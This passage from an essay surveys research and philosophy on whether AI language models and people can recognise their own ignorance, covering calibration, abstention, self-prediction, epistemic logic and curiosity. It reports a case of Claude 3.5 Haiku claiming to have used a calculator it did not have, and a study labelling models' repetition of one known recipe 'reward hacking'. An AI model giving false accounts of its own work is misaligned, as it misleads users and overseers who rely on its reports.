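| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the model is equally consistent, but it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. An estimate based only on consistency would be high for both.

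The trained models often made this mistake. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high estimates to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its estimates also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was lower.

On arithmetic, the same model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-back arithmetic problems were similar to those used in training, while the held-back medical topics, such as ophthalmology, differed more from the training topics. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy in science or medicine, their estimates also followed consistency.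 The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more closely the estimates followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues compare the two kinds of estimate to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model that estimates from consistency uses information about its own current state, which is available for any question. A model that has learned its accuracy on certain kinds of problem is more like a teacher who knows which topics a pupil finds hard, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to new subjects.

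The consistency signal was also present halfway through the network, where the ability to track accuracy had largely disappeared, so the models were not simply copying the signal from their final output probabilities. But on an unfamiliar topic, this kind of training has the same limitation as repeated sampling. It may help a model detect when its answers would vary, but not when it would give the same wrong answer every time.

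### Noticing that a question has no answer, then answering it

Models that reason in writing sometimes work out that they should abstain but answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this in five open reasoning models, using mathematics problems that lacked necessary information or were otherwise flawed. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved.

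The models failed in two ways. Some made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about the price of an appliance. Others kept returning to the same points until they reached the length limit. One model, asked to calculate with an operation that the question never defined, repeatedly returned to the missing definition. At one point it wrote that there might not be enough information, but then it tried another interpretation.

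To find out whether these models could have abstained, the researchers interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. Some models that had made up an answer also abstained when interrupted. Many could explain why the problem was unanswerable, though the researchers had already revealed that it was by asking for an explanation.

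By the end of the models' reasoning, most classifiers that read their internal activity could tell answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time. The models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability when they failed to abstain. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the flaw in unanswerable problems but lack enough confidence to act on it.

"Err knowingly" may be too strong. A classifier can find information in a model's activity that the model itself doesn't use, and it may also pick up traces of how the researchers altered the problems. The interruptions are better evidence because the model itself abstained, but an interruption may also encourage it to give up.

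The researchers then built a system that monitors the internal signal during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when necessary. The table shows its effect on problems from the same collection.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
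| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Abstention rose in every model, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than three percentage points. If the models had no usable information about which problems were flawed, so much extra abstention should have lowered that accuracy much more. However, the flawed problems are unanswerable for everyone, so the result doesn't show that the same method would reveal when a model doesn't know someone's birthday.

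### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A person can often tell whether she knows someone's birthday without seeing a record of her past answers, while a stranger would need that record to guess. Researchers call this advantage privileged access, meaning information about one's own state that an outside observer lacks. A language model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same evidence can.

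In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained other models to predict that same model's behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the model that predicted itself did better, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence that it had privileged access to information about itself.

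Song and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025. A model may predict itself well because it resembles itself, just as a person's identical twin may predict her well without reading her thoughts. They found that models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model had no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity would produce. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models do model themselves better than they model others. It attributes this to the concepts a model has learned, and does not treat these experiments as proof that the model observes its own processing.

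Work from 2026 mostly finds that a model has no advantage over other models in predicting or explaining its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about what would change either their own answers or each other's. A model trained on claims about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage when Llama and Qwen explained themselves instead of each other. A model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

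An outside model can even predict a model's behavior better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they saw their own measured history, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outsider, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information seems to have come from the record.

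*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports evidence for the opposite view. The researchers gave models' explanations of their own behaviour to other models and asked them to predict what the first models would do. These explanations improved the predictions more than explanations written by outside models, even stronger ones. A model's access to its own written reasoning could explain this advantage, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't produce such reasoning. However, the outside models all came from different model families, and a closely related model might have explained the behaviour just as well, so the comparison doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' explanation.

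A model's account of its own work can also be false. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, describes a 2025 case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of a large number. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. Researchers traced its internal steps and found no real calculation, which suggests that it guessed, though their method could have missed some steps.

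These experiments mostly test whether models can predict or explain their own behaviour, not whether they can tell which facts they lack. The output consistency that Yax and colleagues' models tracked might give a model privileged access to which facts it lacks. The trained models could estimate this consistency for a new question from their internal activity, whereas an outsider who couldn't see the probabilities would have to ask the original model the same question many times. But Yax and colleagues did not train one model to predict another's consistency, so a sufficiently similar model might estimate it just as well.

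## Whether anyone can know what they do not know

Even a model that could read its own internal state perfectly might be unable to tell which facts it lacks, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. People have the same difficulty, and logicians have proved that some ignorance must stay hidden from the person who has it. Some philosophers argue that language models cannot admit ignorance at all. The proofs apply to any knower, but the arguments about language models depend partly on how knowledge, assertion and doubt are defined.

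### How error hides ignorance

Epistemic logic studies knowledge through formal rules. One proposed rule, negative introspection, is that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it:

not-K*p* → K(not-K*p*)

People often know when they don't know something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she can't see. There may also be a dog, but it never barks. Zoe can tell that her information fits both a hen alone and a hen with a dog, so she knows that she doesn't know whether there is a dog. Computer scientists and game theorists often assume that idealised reasoners, who have a complete overview of their own information, always know what they don't know.

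The rule fails for someone who is confident and wrong. Suppose a woman is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

1. She believes that she knows Sydney is the capital.
2. She doesn't know it, because it is false and people can know only what is true.
3. By negative introspection, she knows that she doesn't know it.
4. People believe what they know, so she believes that she doesn't know it.

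Lines 1 and 4 give her contradictory beliefs, but she has only made a mistake. Anyone who keeps the rule and assumes that people's beliefs are consistent has to accept that everyone has the modest advantage Socrates claimed, of never thinking they know something they don't.

According to San's *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, hardly any philosopher accepts the rule that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. Even most defenders of the KK principle, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, reject this rule. John Cook Wilson, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that knowing always includes an awareness of knowing. Yet his successor Williamson (2022) recounts in *Where Did It Come From?* that even Cook Wilson allowed that someone in error "doesn't know and is unaware that he doesn't know".

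A database can fail in the same way, so this failure does not depend on human psychology. A program can search an entire database of birthdays and correctly report that it has no entry for a person. If the entry exists but is wrong, the same search returns the wrong date, and nothing in the database marks it as false.

### Gaps that vanish when found

A person might hope to uncover each of her gaps by thinking harder, but she can never know, of a particular matter, that she is unknowingly ignorant of it. As before, I*p* means that she is ignorant whether *p*. Unknowing ignorance is I*p* and not-K(I*p*). Suppose she knew that she was in this condition:

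1. K(I*p* and not-K(I*p*)). Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so K(I*p*).
2. Whatever she knows is true, so not-K(I*p*), which contradicts line 1.

A person who is unknowingly ignorant of Kalai's birthday cannot know that she is, because she would then know that she was ignorant of it, and her ignorance would no longer be unknowing. Similarly, a written statement that a page is blank can be true only if it is on another page. Someone else can know that the person is unknowingly ignorant, and she can later know that she was.

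A related proof, the Church–Fitch theorem, shows that if someone doesn't know some truth, there is also a truth they cannot know. If it is raining and a woman doesn't know it, then the sentence "it is raining and she doesn't know that it is" is true. But she cannot know the whole sentence, because she would have to know that it is raining, and that would make the second half false.

### What Fine's proof adds

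People also say "I don't know whether I know that", for example when a name seems familiar. This is second-order ignorance, II*p*, and Fine proves that nobody can know they are in it if the KK principle holds. *We Don’t Know We Don’t Know* sets out the steps:

1. Suppose she is ignorant whether she is ignorant about *p*.
2. Then she doesn't know the answer. If she did, she would know that she knew it, by the KK principle, and so would know that she wasn't ignorant.
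3. So she is ignorant about *p* and doesn't know that she is, which is unknowing ignorance.
4. If she knew line 1, she could follow this reasoning and know that she was unknowingly ignorant, which the two-line proof rules out.

She is therefore ignorant at every higher level too. She can't know that she is in second-order ignorance, and she can't know that she isn't, because that would be false. So she is ignorant of her second-order ignorance, and the same reasoning applies at each level above. Fan, in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, notes that some researchers consider this collapse of the higher levels a disadvantage.

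"I don't know whether I know that" seems an ordinary thing to say and often seems right. On Fine's assumptions, this statement can be true, but the speaker can't know that it is. *We Don't Know We Don't Know* argues that people can still be justified in asserting it.

The alternative is to give up the KK principle. A nervous student may know a date without knowing that she knows it, and be well aware of her uncertainty. The proof then fails at line 2, and she can know that she is in second-order ignorance. The two-line proof doesn't use the KK principle, so giving up the principle doesn't affect it.

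### Williamson's argument

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues against the KK principle, and more generally against the idea that people can always tell what state they are in. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems luminous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes his counterexample, a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She pays close attention all morning but can't notice a change over one millisecond.

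1. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been false, and the two moments are almost identical.
2. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold, she knows it.
3. So if she feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold a millisecond later.
4. She feels cold at dawn. Applying line 3 millions of times, she still feels cold at noon.

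Line 4 is false, so Williamson rejects the assumption that feeling cold is luminous. At some moment she feels cold without being in a position to know it. The same argument works for anything people gain or lose gradually, including knowledge. As someone forgets a French word, there will be a time when she no longer knows it but is not yet in a position to know that she has forgotten it.

A second version is a direct argument against the KK principle. Suppose a tree is 100 inches tall, and someone looking at it from far away knows that it isn't 110. She can't distinguish heights an inch apart by sight, so if she knows that the tree isn't a given height, it also isn't an inch shorter than that height. Suppose she knows this too. By the KK principle, she knows that she knows the tree isn't 110 inches, so she can work out that it isn't 109. Repeating the step, she rules out 108, 107 and eventually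 100, its actual height. The simplest way to avoid this false conclusion is to deny that whenever she knows something, she knows that she knows it.

Most critics attack the first premise of the argument about feeling cold. Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, argues that Williamson uses the wrong version of the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false. Feeling cold might, for instance, be the same thing as believing that one feels cold, in which case the belief could never be false. This wouldn't save the KK principle, because people can believe they know something when they don't.

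Other critics reject the requirement altogether. In an example by Neta and Rohrbaugh, a man drinks pure water beside a woman who has won the lottery and would have poisoned his water if she had lost. He seems to know that the water is pure, though his belief could easily have been false. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the premise is plausible even without the requirement. If someone feels cold, then stops feeling cold a millisecond later and can't notice any change, it is hard to see how they could have known that they felt cold before.

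*Are We Luminous?* defends the premise with an empirical assumption that certain dispositions structure people's beliefs. If Williamson's argument depends on such facts about people, it may not apply to every machine. Software can read the probability that a language model gives to a token to many decimal places, whereas people struggle to distinguish feelings a millisecond apart. But an exact reading of a model's state doesn't show that its answer is true, because a model that reliably picks the same wrong option would give that option a high probability.

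### Could people find every gap in principle?

Under a weaker version of negative introspection, people who don't know something may not know that they don't, but it is always possible for them to know this. The weaker rule might survive these arguments. But San shows that, together with an equally weakened KK principle (if one knows something, it is possible to know that one knows it), it implies both of the original rules, including negative introspection, which nearly everyone rejects. Philosophers who reject negative introspection can therefore keep at most one of the weak rules.

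San also tests the weaker rule on a standard sceptical story, in which scientists keep someone's brain in a vat and feed it the experiences of a normal life. Suppose that people outside vats know that they are not in one, and that everyone, including the victim, knows this. The victim doesn't know that she isn't in a vat, since she is in one. If she knew that she didn't know it, she could work out that she was in a vat, because people outside vats do know. But she can't tell that she is in one, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know. The story refutes negative introspection. It refutes the weaker rule only if the victim could not possibly discover the truth, and San is unsure about that, because the victim might learn it some other way, such as by divine revelation.

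If a prime minister resigned last night, a hiker who has seen no news no longer knows who holds the office, even though her state of mind is the same as it was yesterday, when she did know. A language model whose training ended before the resignation is in a similar position, except that developers can tell it when its training ended, which gives it a reason for doubt. The hiker could also reason that politics can change quickly. Both can know that some of their beliefs may be out of date without knowing which.

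### A fair standard for people and models

If nobody can know all of their own ignorance, it would be unfair to demand it of a model. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, treats ignorance about one's own ignorance as fundamental, since people can't identify the limits of what they know. But people can still be better or worse at recognising their ignorance. Williamson argues that for any non-trivial rule of conduct, people sometimes can't know whether they are following it. For example, they sometimes break promises without realising it. People also can't always tell whether they are following the rule "say that you don't know when you don't know", but researchers can count how often they follow it.

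The fair standard is therefore whether someone can judge how often they are wrong, even if they can't identify every mistake. A well-calibrated quiz contestant who is 90% sure of each of her 100 answers can expect about ten to be wrong. She doesn't know which ten, because she would stop believing any answer she knew was wrong. Her confidence is still accurate, and none of the proofs rules out a person or a machine judging their own answers this well.

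The proofs rule out finding every gap in one's knowledge, but they are as compatible with finding 99% of the gaps as with finding 1%, so they don't justify finding only a few. How many gaps a given model finds is an empirical question.

For *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (2024), Jacomy and Borra asked several models in 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, wording the request 32 ways. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers about a person agreed. They conclude that models know some things but have no self-knowledge, so their ignorance remains a complete "unknown unknown".

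"Complete" is too strong, because the experiment didn't test whether the models could signal that they didn't know. The prompts were unfinished sentences that called for a date and didn't invite the models to decline. In later experiments that let models abstain, their confidence influenced whether they did. But the birth dates do show why agreement between answers needs checking against the truth for each model. For each of 20 people, Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave the same date under all 32 wordings, but only one of those 20 dates was correct.

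### Whether a model has any knowledge to lack

The statistical standard assumes that a model can know things. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) deny this in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. On the traditional definition, someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Krzanowski and Lipińska argue that believing something means assenting to it in thought, which takes a mind. In their view, a model has no mental states and therefore no beliefs to justify, so attributing human-like knowledge to it is a category mistake.

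If they are right, "I don't know" is always true of a model, even when it then gives the right answer. It would be useless as an admission, because it would be as true for the capital of France as for an obscure birthday. Nor would the model be ignorant of the birthday in the ordinary sense, since only something that can know things can be ignorant of them.

A newer definition of knowledge doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to count as knowing something. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck, and most philosophers agreed that these people lacked knowledge. His cases show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but not that knowledge is possible without belief. Williamson doubts that knowledge can be analysed as belief plus other conditions. He considers knowing a mental state in its own right, so a system without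 a mind would not know anything on his account either.

Reliabilism is more promising. It holds, roughly, that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how. Krzanowski and Lipińska concede that this allows for knowledge in animals and machines. Anyone who argues that models can know things still has to say what counts as a belief, and might propose a stable tendency to give an answer and act on it. The critics would call that a redefinition, and they may be right, but definitions of knowledge have always been open to dispute. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restate several standard definitions so that they could apply to language models, propose a way of testing for the most relevant ones, and survey 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they prefer and whether models can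 know things.

Evidence can show whether a model's answers are reliable, whether they stay consistent when questions are reworded, and whether the model abstains more often when its answers are unreliable, but not whether reliability without conscious assent should be called "knowledge". Krzanowski and Lipińska coin the term "knowledgeS" for the organised output that models produce. Whichever term we use, we can still ask whether a model signals when it has none to offer.

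### Whether models are indifferent to truth

Another objection grants that models may produce true sentences but holds that they do so without any concern for truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make this argument in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), taking the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it makes the right impression.

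*The Polite Liar* applies Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to training on human ratings, which can reward a false answer for its fluency and tone. The paper calls the result structural indifference, or bullshit without a bullshitter, because it requires no intent to mislead.

This objection applies to admissions of ignorance as well as to answers. In one of the paper's examples, a commercial chatbot with no clock states the exact time in Tokyo. When the user points this out, it apologises and agrees that it has no access to the time. The admission is true, but the chatbot may have produced both it and the invented time because they were what the user seemed to want. A chatbot trained on users who admire modesty would say "I don't know" more often without being any more honest.

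Frankfurt's label matters less than the charge that truth makes no difference to a model's output. It therefore doesn't help much to reply that indifference, in the ordinary sense, is an attitude, and that something without attitudes can't be indifferent. The charge can be tested, and for many models it is false. Developers also reward models for correct answers, and Damani and colleagues rewarded one for stating its confidence accurately. In such training, truth directly affects what the model learns to output. *The Polite Liar* itself recommends adding evidence and calibrated uncertainty to the reward, which would be pointless if indifference were built into every language model.

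A model trained to be accurate can give reliable information about its ignorance even if, as a critic might say, it cares only about reward and not about accuracy. Many students study only for marks. If such a student has learned to leave a blank exactly when she doesn't know the answer, her blanks reliably show what she doesn't know. Whether they are also honest in a moral sense depends on what honesty requires. To find out whether a model resembles this student or the chatbot with no clock, researchers can change what the user appears to want while holding the model's chance of being right fixed, and then do the reverse.

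### Whether a model's output is an assertion

Admitting something means asserting it, and perhaps only people can make assertions. Many philosophers hold that one should assert only what one knows, which would explain why "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds so odd. Someone who breaks this rule can be criticised, lose credibility and take the statement back. If asserting means accepting this kind of responsibility, a chatbot that doesn't accept it isn't asserting anything. Its "I don't know" would then be no more an admission than the "sold out" light on a vending machine.

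*The Polite Liar* avoids the problem by judging outputs by their function. "The capital of France is Paris" works as a claim to knowledge because readers rely on it as one, so they can ask whether the evidence supports it without attributing a mind to the model. *We Don’t Know We Don’t Know* provides a formal precedent. Its logic counts an assertion as justified when a proof of its content exists, whatever the speaker believes or intends. But logicians designed it to study how assertions relate to proofs, not to settle who or what can make an assertion.

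This objection also conflicts with the charge of bullshit, because a bullshitter has to present something as true. If a chatbot's sentences are no more assertions than the light on the machine is, they can mislead a customer but can't be bullshit. A critic who makes both claims has to drop or weaken one of them.

Even if the objection were right, a model's "I don't know" could still be useful. A vending machine's "sold out" light is useful if it comes on because the machine is empty rather than at random. Engineers can check whether it does, and researchers can likewise check whether a model outputs "I don't know" because it lacks the answer. Whether that output counts as telling someone, and therefore as an admission in the full sense, depends on how much responsibility the definition of "telling" includes.

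### Whether admission requires felt doubt

When a person says "I don't know", she is often reporting an experience. She searches her memory and finds nothing, or feels that she can almost remember a name. One could argue that the words are an admission only because they express this experience. A program could copy every outward sign of doubt without having the experience, just as a thermometer can read minus ten without feeling cold.

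But people often admit ignorance without feeling any doubt. Asked for the ten-thousandth digit of pi, most would say at once that they don't know it, because they infer this from never having learned it. A patient with memory loss may say she doesn't know what she did yesterday because her doctor has told her she can't retain it. So admitting ignorance can't require a feeling of doubt at the time.

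Feelings are also imperfect evidence of ignorance. Koriat's students felt that they knew answers when misleading fragments came to mind, and if Williamson is right, people can't always tell even what they are feeling. So felt doubt isn't an infallible guide to what people don't know, but it might still help them learn from experience, as Cash and colleagues suggested. Experiments can test that claim because it is about performance, and the group's own trivia results already count against it.

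A weaker version of the objection requires only that speakers be able to feel doubt, even if they don't feel it every time they admit ignorance. This would exclude models if they feel nothing. What a model says about its feelings can't settle whether it has any, because it learned to express doubt from people who felt it. Even if researchers could settle that, whether something without feelings can "admit" anything would still depend on how the word is defined.

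Goupil and colleagues concluded that 20-month-olds noticed their own ignorance from the fact that they asked for help more often on harder trials. The infants could not say what they felt. Researchers can also measure when a language model asks for help. A critic can object that infants have human brains and so probably feel something like adult doubt, while there is no similar reason to assume that a model does. That justifies more confidence about the infants' feelings, but the experiment measured when they asked for help, not what they felt.

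## Curiosity and asking questions

Someone who notices that she doesn't know something can look for the answer or ask for it. In Plato's *Meno*, the young nobleman Meno wonders how this is possible, since people who have no idea what they are looking for won't know where to start or recognise the answer when they find it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: people don't need to look for what they already know, and they can't look for what they don't know.

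The dilemma works only if people know either everything about a thing or nothing. The passer-by who doesn't know Kalai's birthday knows that he has one, that it is one of 366 dates, and that his colleagues might know it. This is enough for her to search and to recognise an answer. The dilemma is harder to resolve for people who don't know that they are ignorant. A woman who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no reason to look it up.

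In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how long the sides of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy confidently doubles the sides, which gives 16 square feet instead of 8. He then tries three feet, gets 9, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno that the boy is now better off, because he will be glad to look for the answer, whereas before he thought he had it.

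In 1994 the psychologist George Loewenstein explained curiosity in a similar way. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* summarises his "information gap" account, in which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Curiosity can grow with knowledge, because partial knowledge makes the gap noticeable. Someone who knows three of the fifty American state capitals will probably think of herself as knowing three, but someone who knows 47 will think of the three she is missing.

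Later, Liquin and Lombrozo found that curiosity also depends partly on whether people expect to learn from exploring further. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that people are likely to be curious when they feel they are about to learn something. This feeling resembles the feeling of knowing and is presumably just as fallible.

### Learning progress

People usually have many gaps they could try to fill. The learning-progress account says that they are most curious about whatever they are getting better at fastest. *The Curious U* expresses this as

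curiosity about a task ∝ rate of change in competence at that task

Suppose a pianist plays her scales with 98% of the notes right, the same as last week. On a new sonata she has improved from 60% to 75%, and on a concerto far too hard for her she is still at 20%. Her progress is 15 points on the sonata and zero on the others, so she should be most curious about the sonata. If she practised whatever she played worst, she would spend her time on the concerto and learn little. Researchers first proposed this rule of following progress as a computationally simple way for artificial agents to choose what to learn, and only later suggested that human brains use it.

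*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested this by letting people choose freely among several learning activities. Their choices depended partly on how often they were right and partly on how fast they were improving. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and Mars) found much the same with a different task. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment when they were learning more from it, though they also preferred environments that looked new.

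Researchers still disagree about how to calculate progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the size of a change should count, whatever its direction. By their measure, the pianist would also become curious about a piece she had suddenly started playing badly. That seems sensible, because a sudden drop can mean something has changed and there is more to learn.

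### What children ask

Infants ask for help before they can talk, and once they can talk they ask many questions. According to *Young Children’s Directed Question Asking in Preschool Classrooms*, parents of children aged one to five reported an average of 76 questions an hour in conversations with adults at home. The figure is probably rough, because it would be hard to record so many questions while talking to a child. *What makes this a wug?* cites studies in which children changed what they thought or did after hearing an answer, so they are not just asking for attention.

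Even very curious children take years to learn to ask good questions. Researchers study this skill with the game of 20 questions, in which a player tries to identify an object with as few yes/no questions as possible. "Is it the apple?" tests one object, while "Is it a fruit?" can rule out many at once. With 16 equally likely objects, a player who halves the field each time needs four questions, while one who tests the objects individually needs 8.4 on average. *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* reports that about 95% of preschoolers' questions and 83% of second graders' (ages seven to eight) tested a single object. By fifth grade, about three years later, 80% of questions asked about a feature that several objects shared.

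### Curiosity as a reward

Some programs learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions and repeat those that earn a reward. Engineers have built a form of curiosity into such programs by adding an extra reward for exploring. This can help when the only other reward is at the end of a long maze, because a program moving at random may never reach it and so has nothing to learn from.

In 2017, Pathak and colleagues based this extra reward on prediction error. Their program predicts what it will see after each action and earns more the further the prediction is from what happens:

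reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a numerical summary of the next image, and η (eta) sets the size of the reward. A familiar corridor is easy to predict and soon earns nothing, so the program moves on to places it hasn't seen. With no other reward, it learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

This reward fails when something is unpredictable but the program can't learn anything from it. Suppose a television shows a 1 or a 0 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the program watches. Once the rest of the maze is predictable, the television is the most rewarding thing in it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Pathak's team had tried to avoid it by training the features to capture only what the program's actions affect, so that the program would ignore things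 like leaves moving in the wind. But in 2018, Burda, Pathak and others gave a program a remote control that switched a television in its maze to a random picture. The program's actions now affected the noise, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had proposed fixing this in 1991 by rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. The program's error in predicting the television stays at 0.25, so it gets no reward for watching. This is the same learning-progress rule, and its practical difficulty is that a program has to spend time on an activity before it can measure whether it is improving.

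Language models also learn by reducing prediction error, but their developers choose the training text, so a model doesn't decide what to learn next. It does face such decisions when it works as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal. Some researchers use language models to choose interesting tasks for other learning systems, assuming that the models have learned what people find interesting.

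### Choosing which potions to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a computer game about alchemy. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and then picked two or four ingredients in order. The flask filled with the potion if the order was right and stayed empty otherwise. Some potions had other potions as ingredients, so one recipe could help with another.

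Players first practiced each potion twice, then had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. Finally, they took a surprise test, with four attempts at each of the six potions and two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The 175 human participants also got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort they made to learn was largely their own choice.

Players had enough time to learn every recipe. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print in full, two potions have 24 possible ingredient orders each and four have 12 each, so a player who tried every order would need at most 96 turns to find all six recipes.

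Five language models played a text version 50 times each, with all their earlier turns in the context. Other researchers had trained one of them, Centaur, on psychology experiments to imitate people. The table also includes a follow-up with GPT-5.4. The last column gives the entropy of the players' choices, calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often.

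| Player | Right during free turns | Right on the test (six potions) | Chose the same potion as last turn | Spread of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4 (web version) | 27% | 18% | 84% | 0.30 |

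People did better on the test than during the free turns because they had spent many of those turns trying wrong recipes. They moved between potions and often tested ingredients in a regular order, which meant they didn't have to remember every failure. Once they had found the recipes, they tended to cycle through them, as if rehearsing.

GPT-5, by contrast, usually found one easy recipe and brewed it again and again. Its median score was 100% during the free turns but 17% on the test, or one in six, which is what a player who knew only one recipe would get. According to the learning-progress account, a recipe that always works should soon become boring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, always the first on the list, but usually failed to find its recipe. Centaur switched between potions more than people did and learned little.

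Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, so a language model can explore widely without being told to. But its runs resembled each other more than people's did. On the two new potions, it got 9% right and people got 15%, which was not a significant difference.

GPT-5 ran on its minimal reasoning setting, which might have made it look less curious than it could be. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, its test score rose to 32%, but it repeated its last potion even more often, on 98% of turns. Prompting it to act like a student in the experiment made almost no difference. GPT-5.4 ran on a medium reasoning setting and played through a web page that matched the human version, but it also tended to repeat the same choices, often including ones that didn't work. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the newest may behave more like Gemini.

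Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. The term seems harsh, because nobody had asked them to learn. The prompt described a potion-making game and included the question, "Which potion would you like to create?" A model that keeps making a potion successfully has done nothing wrong. Many people learned all the recipes without being asked to, although students in a psychology experiment may have suspected they would be tested. Telling the models about the test in advance would help show whether they lacked the ability to explore or just had no reason to.

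### Curious questions in conversation

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions in four large public collections of chatbot conversations. It counted a question as curious if it explored reasons, assumptions, alternatives or other points of view, such as "What assumptions are you making?" It did not count questions that only helped with the task, such as "What format should I use?", or questions like "Would you like me to continue?" By this definition, 17 to 28% of all questions were curious.

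That range understates how curious the models were, because the total includes question marks in stories, quizzes and other text they wrote for users. The table leaves these out.

| Collection | Questions put to the user | Curious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 39% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 29% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 28% |
| LMSYS | 159,918 | 33,938 | 21% |

People wrote the assistant's replies in OASST1, and their share of curious questions falls within the range for the models. The comparison is loose because the collections differ in topics and users, but it suggests that the low share may have as much to do with the assistant role as with language models. The models in the other three collections are also several years old.

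The definition leaves out much of what curiosity normally involves. A model that asks "What do you mean by X?" is asking for something it lacks, yet the question counts as clarification. "What assumptions are you making?" may be more like a question a teacher asks to make a pupil think. Borah and colleagues use "model curiosity" only as a name for such behaviour and don't claim that it reflects a mental state.

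Users may become more curious when a model asks curious questions. In the three collections with real model replies, users' next messages were 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more likely to express curiosity after a curious question than after another kind of question in similar conversations. But when the researchers followed a smaller set of conversations for five turns, users were less curious than the comparison group for the first three turns. Models also tend to ask curious questions when users are already exploring a topic, so the link may not be causal.

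### Asking for what is missing

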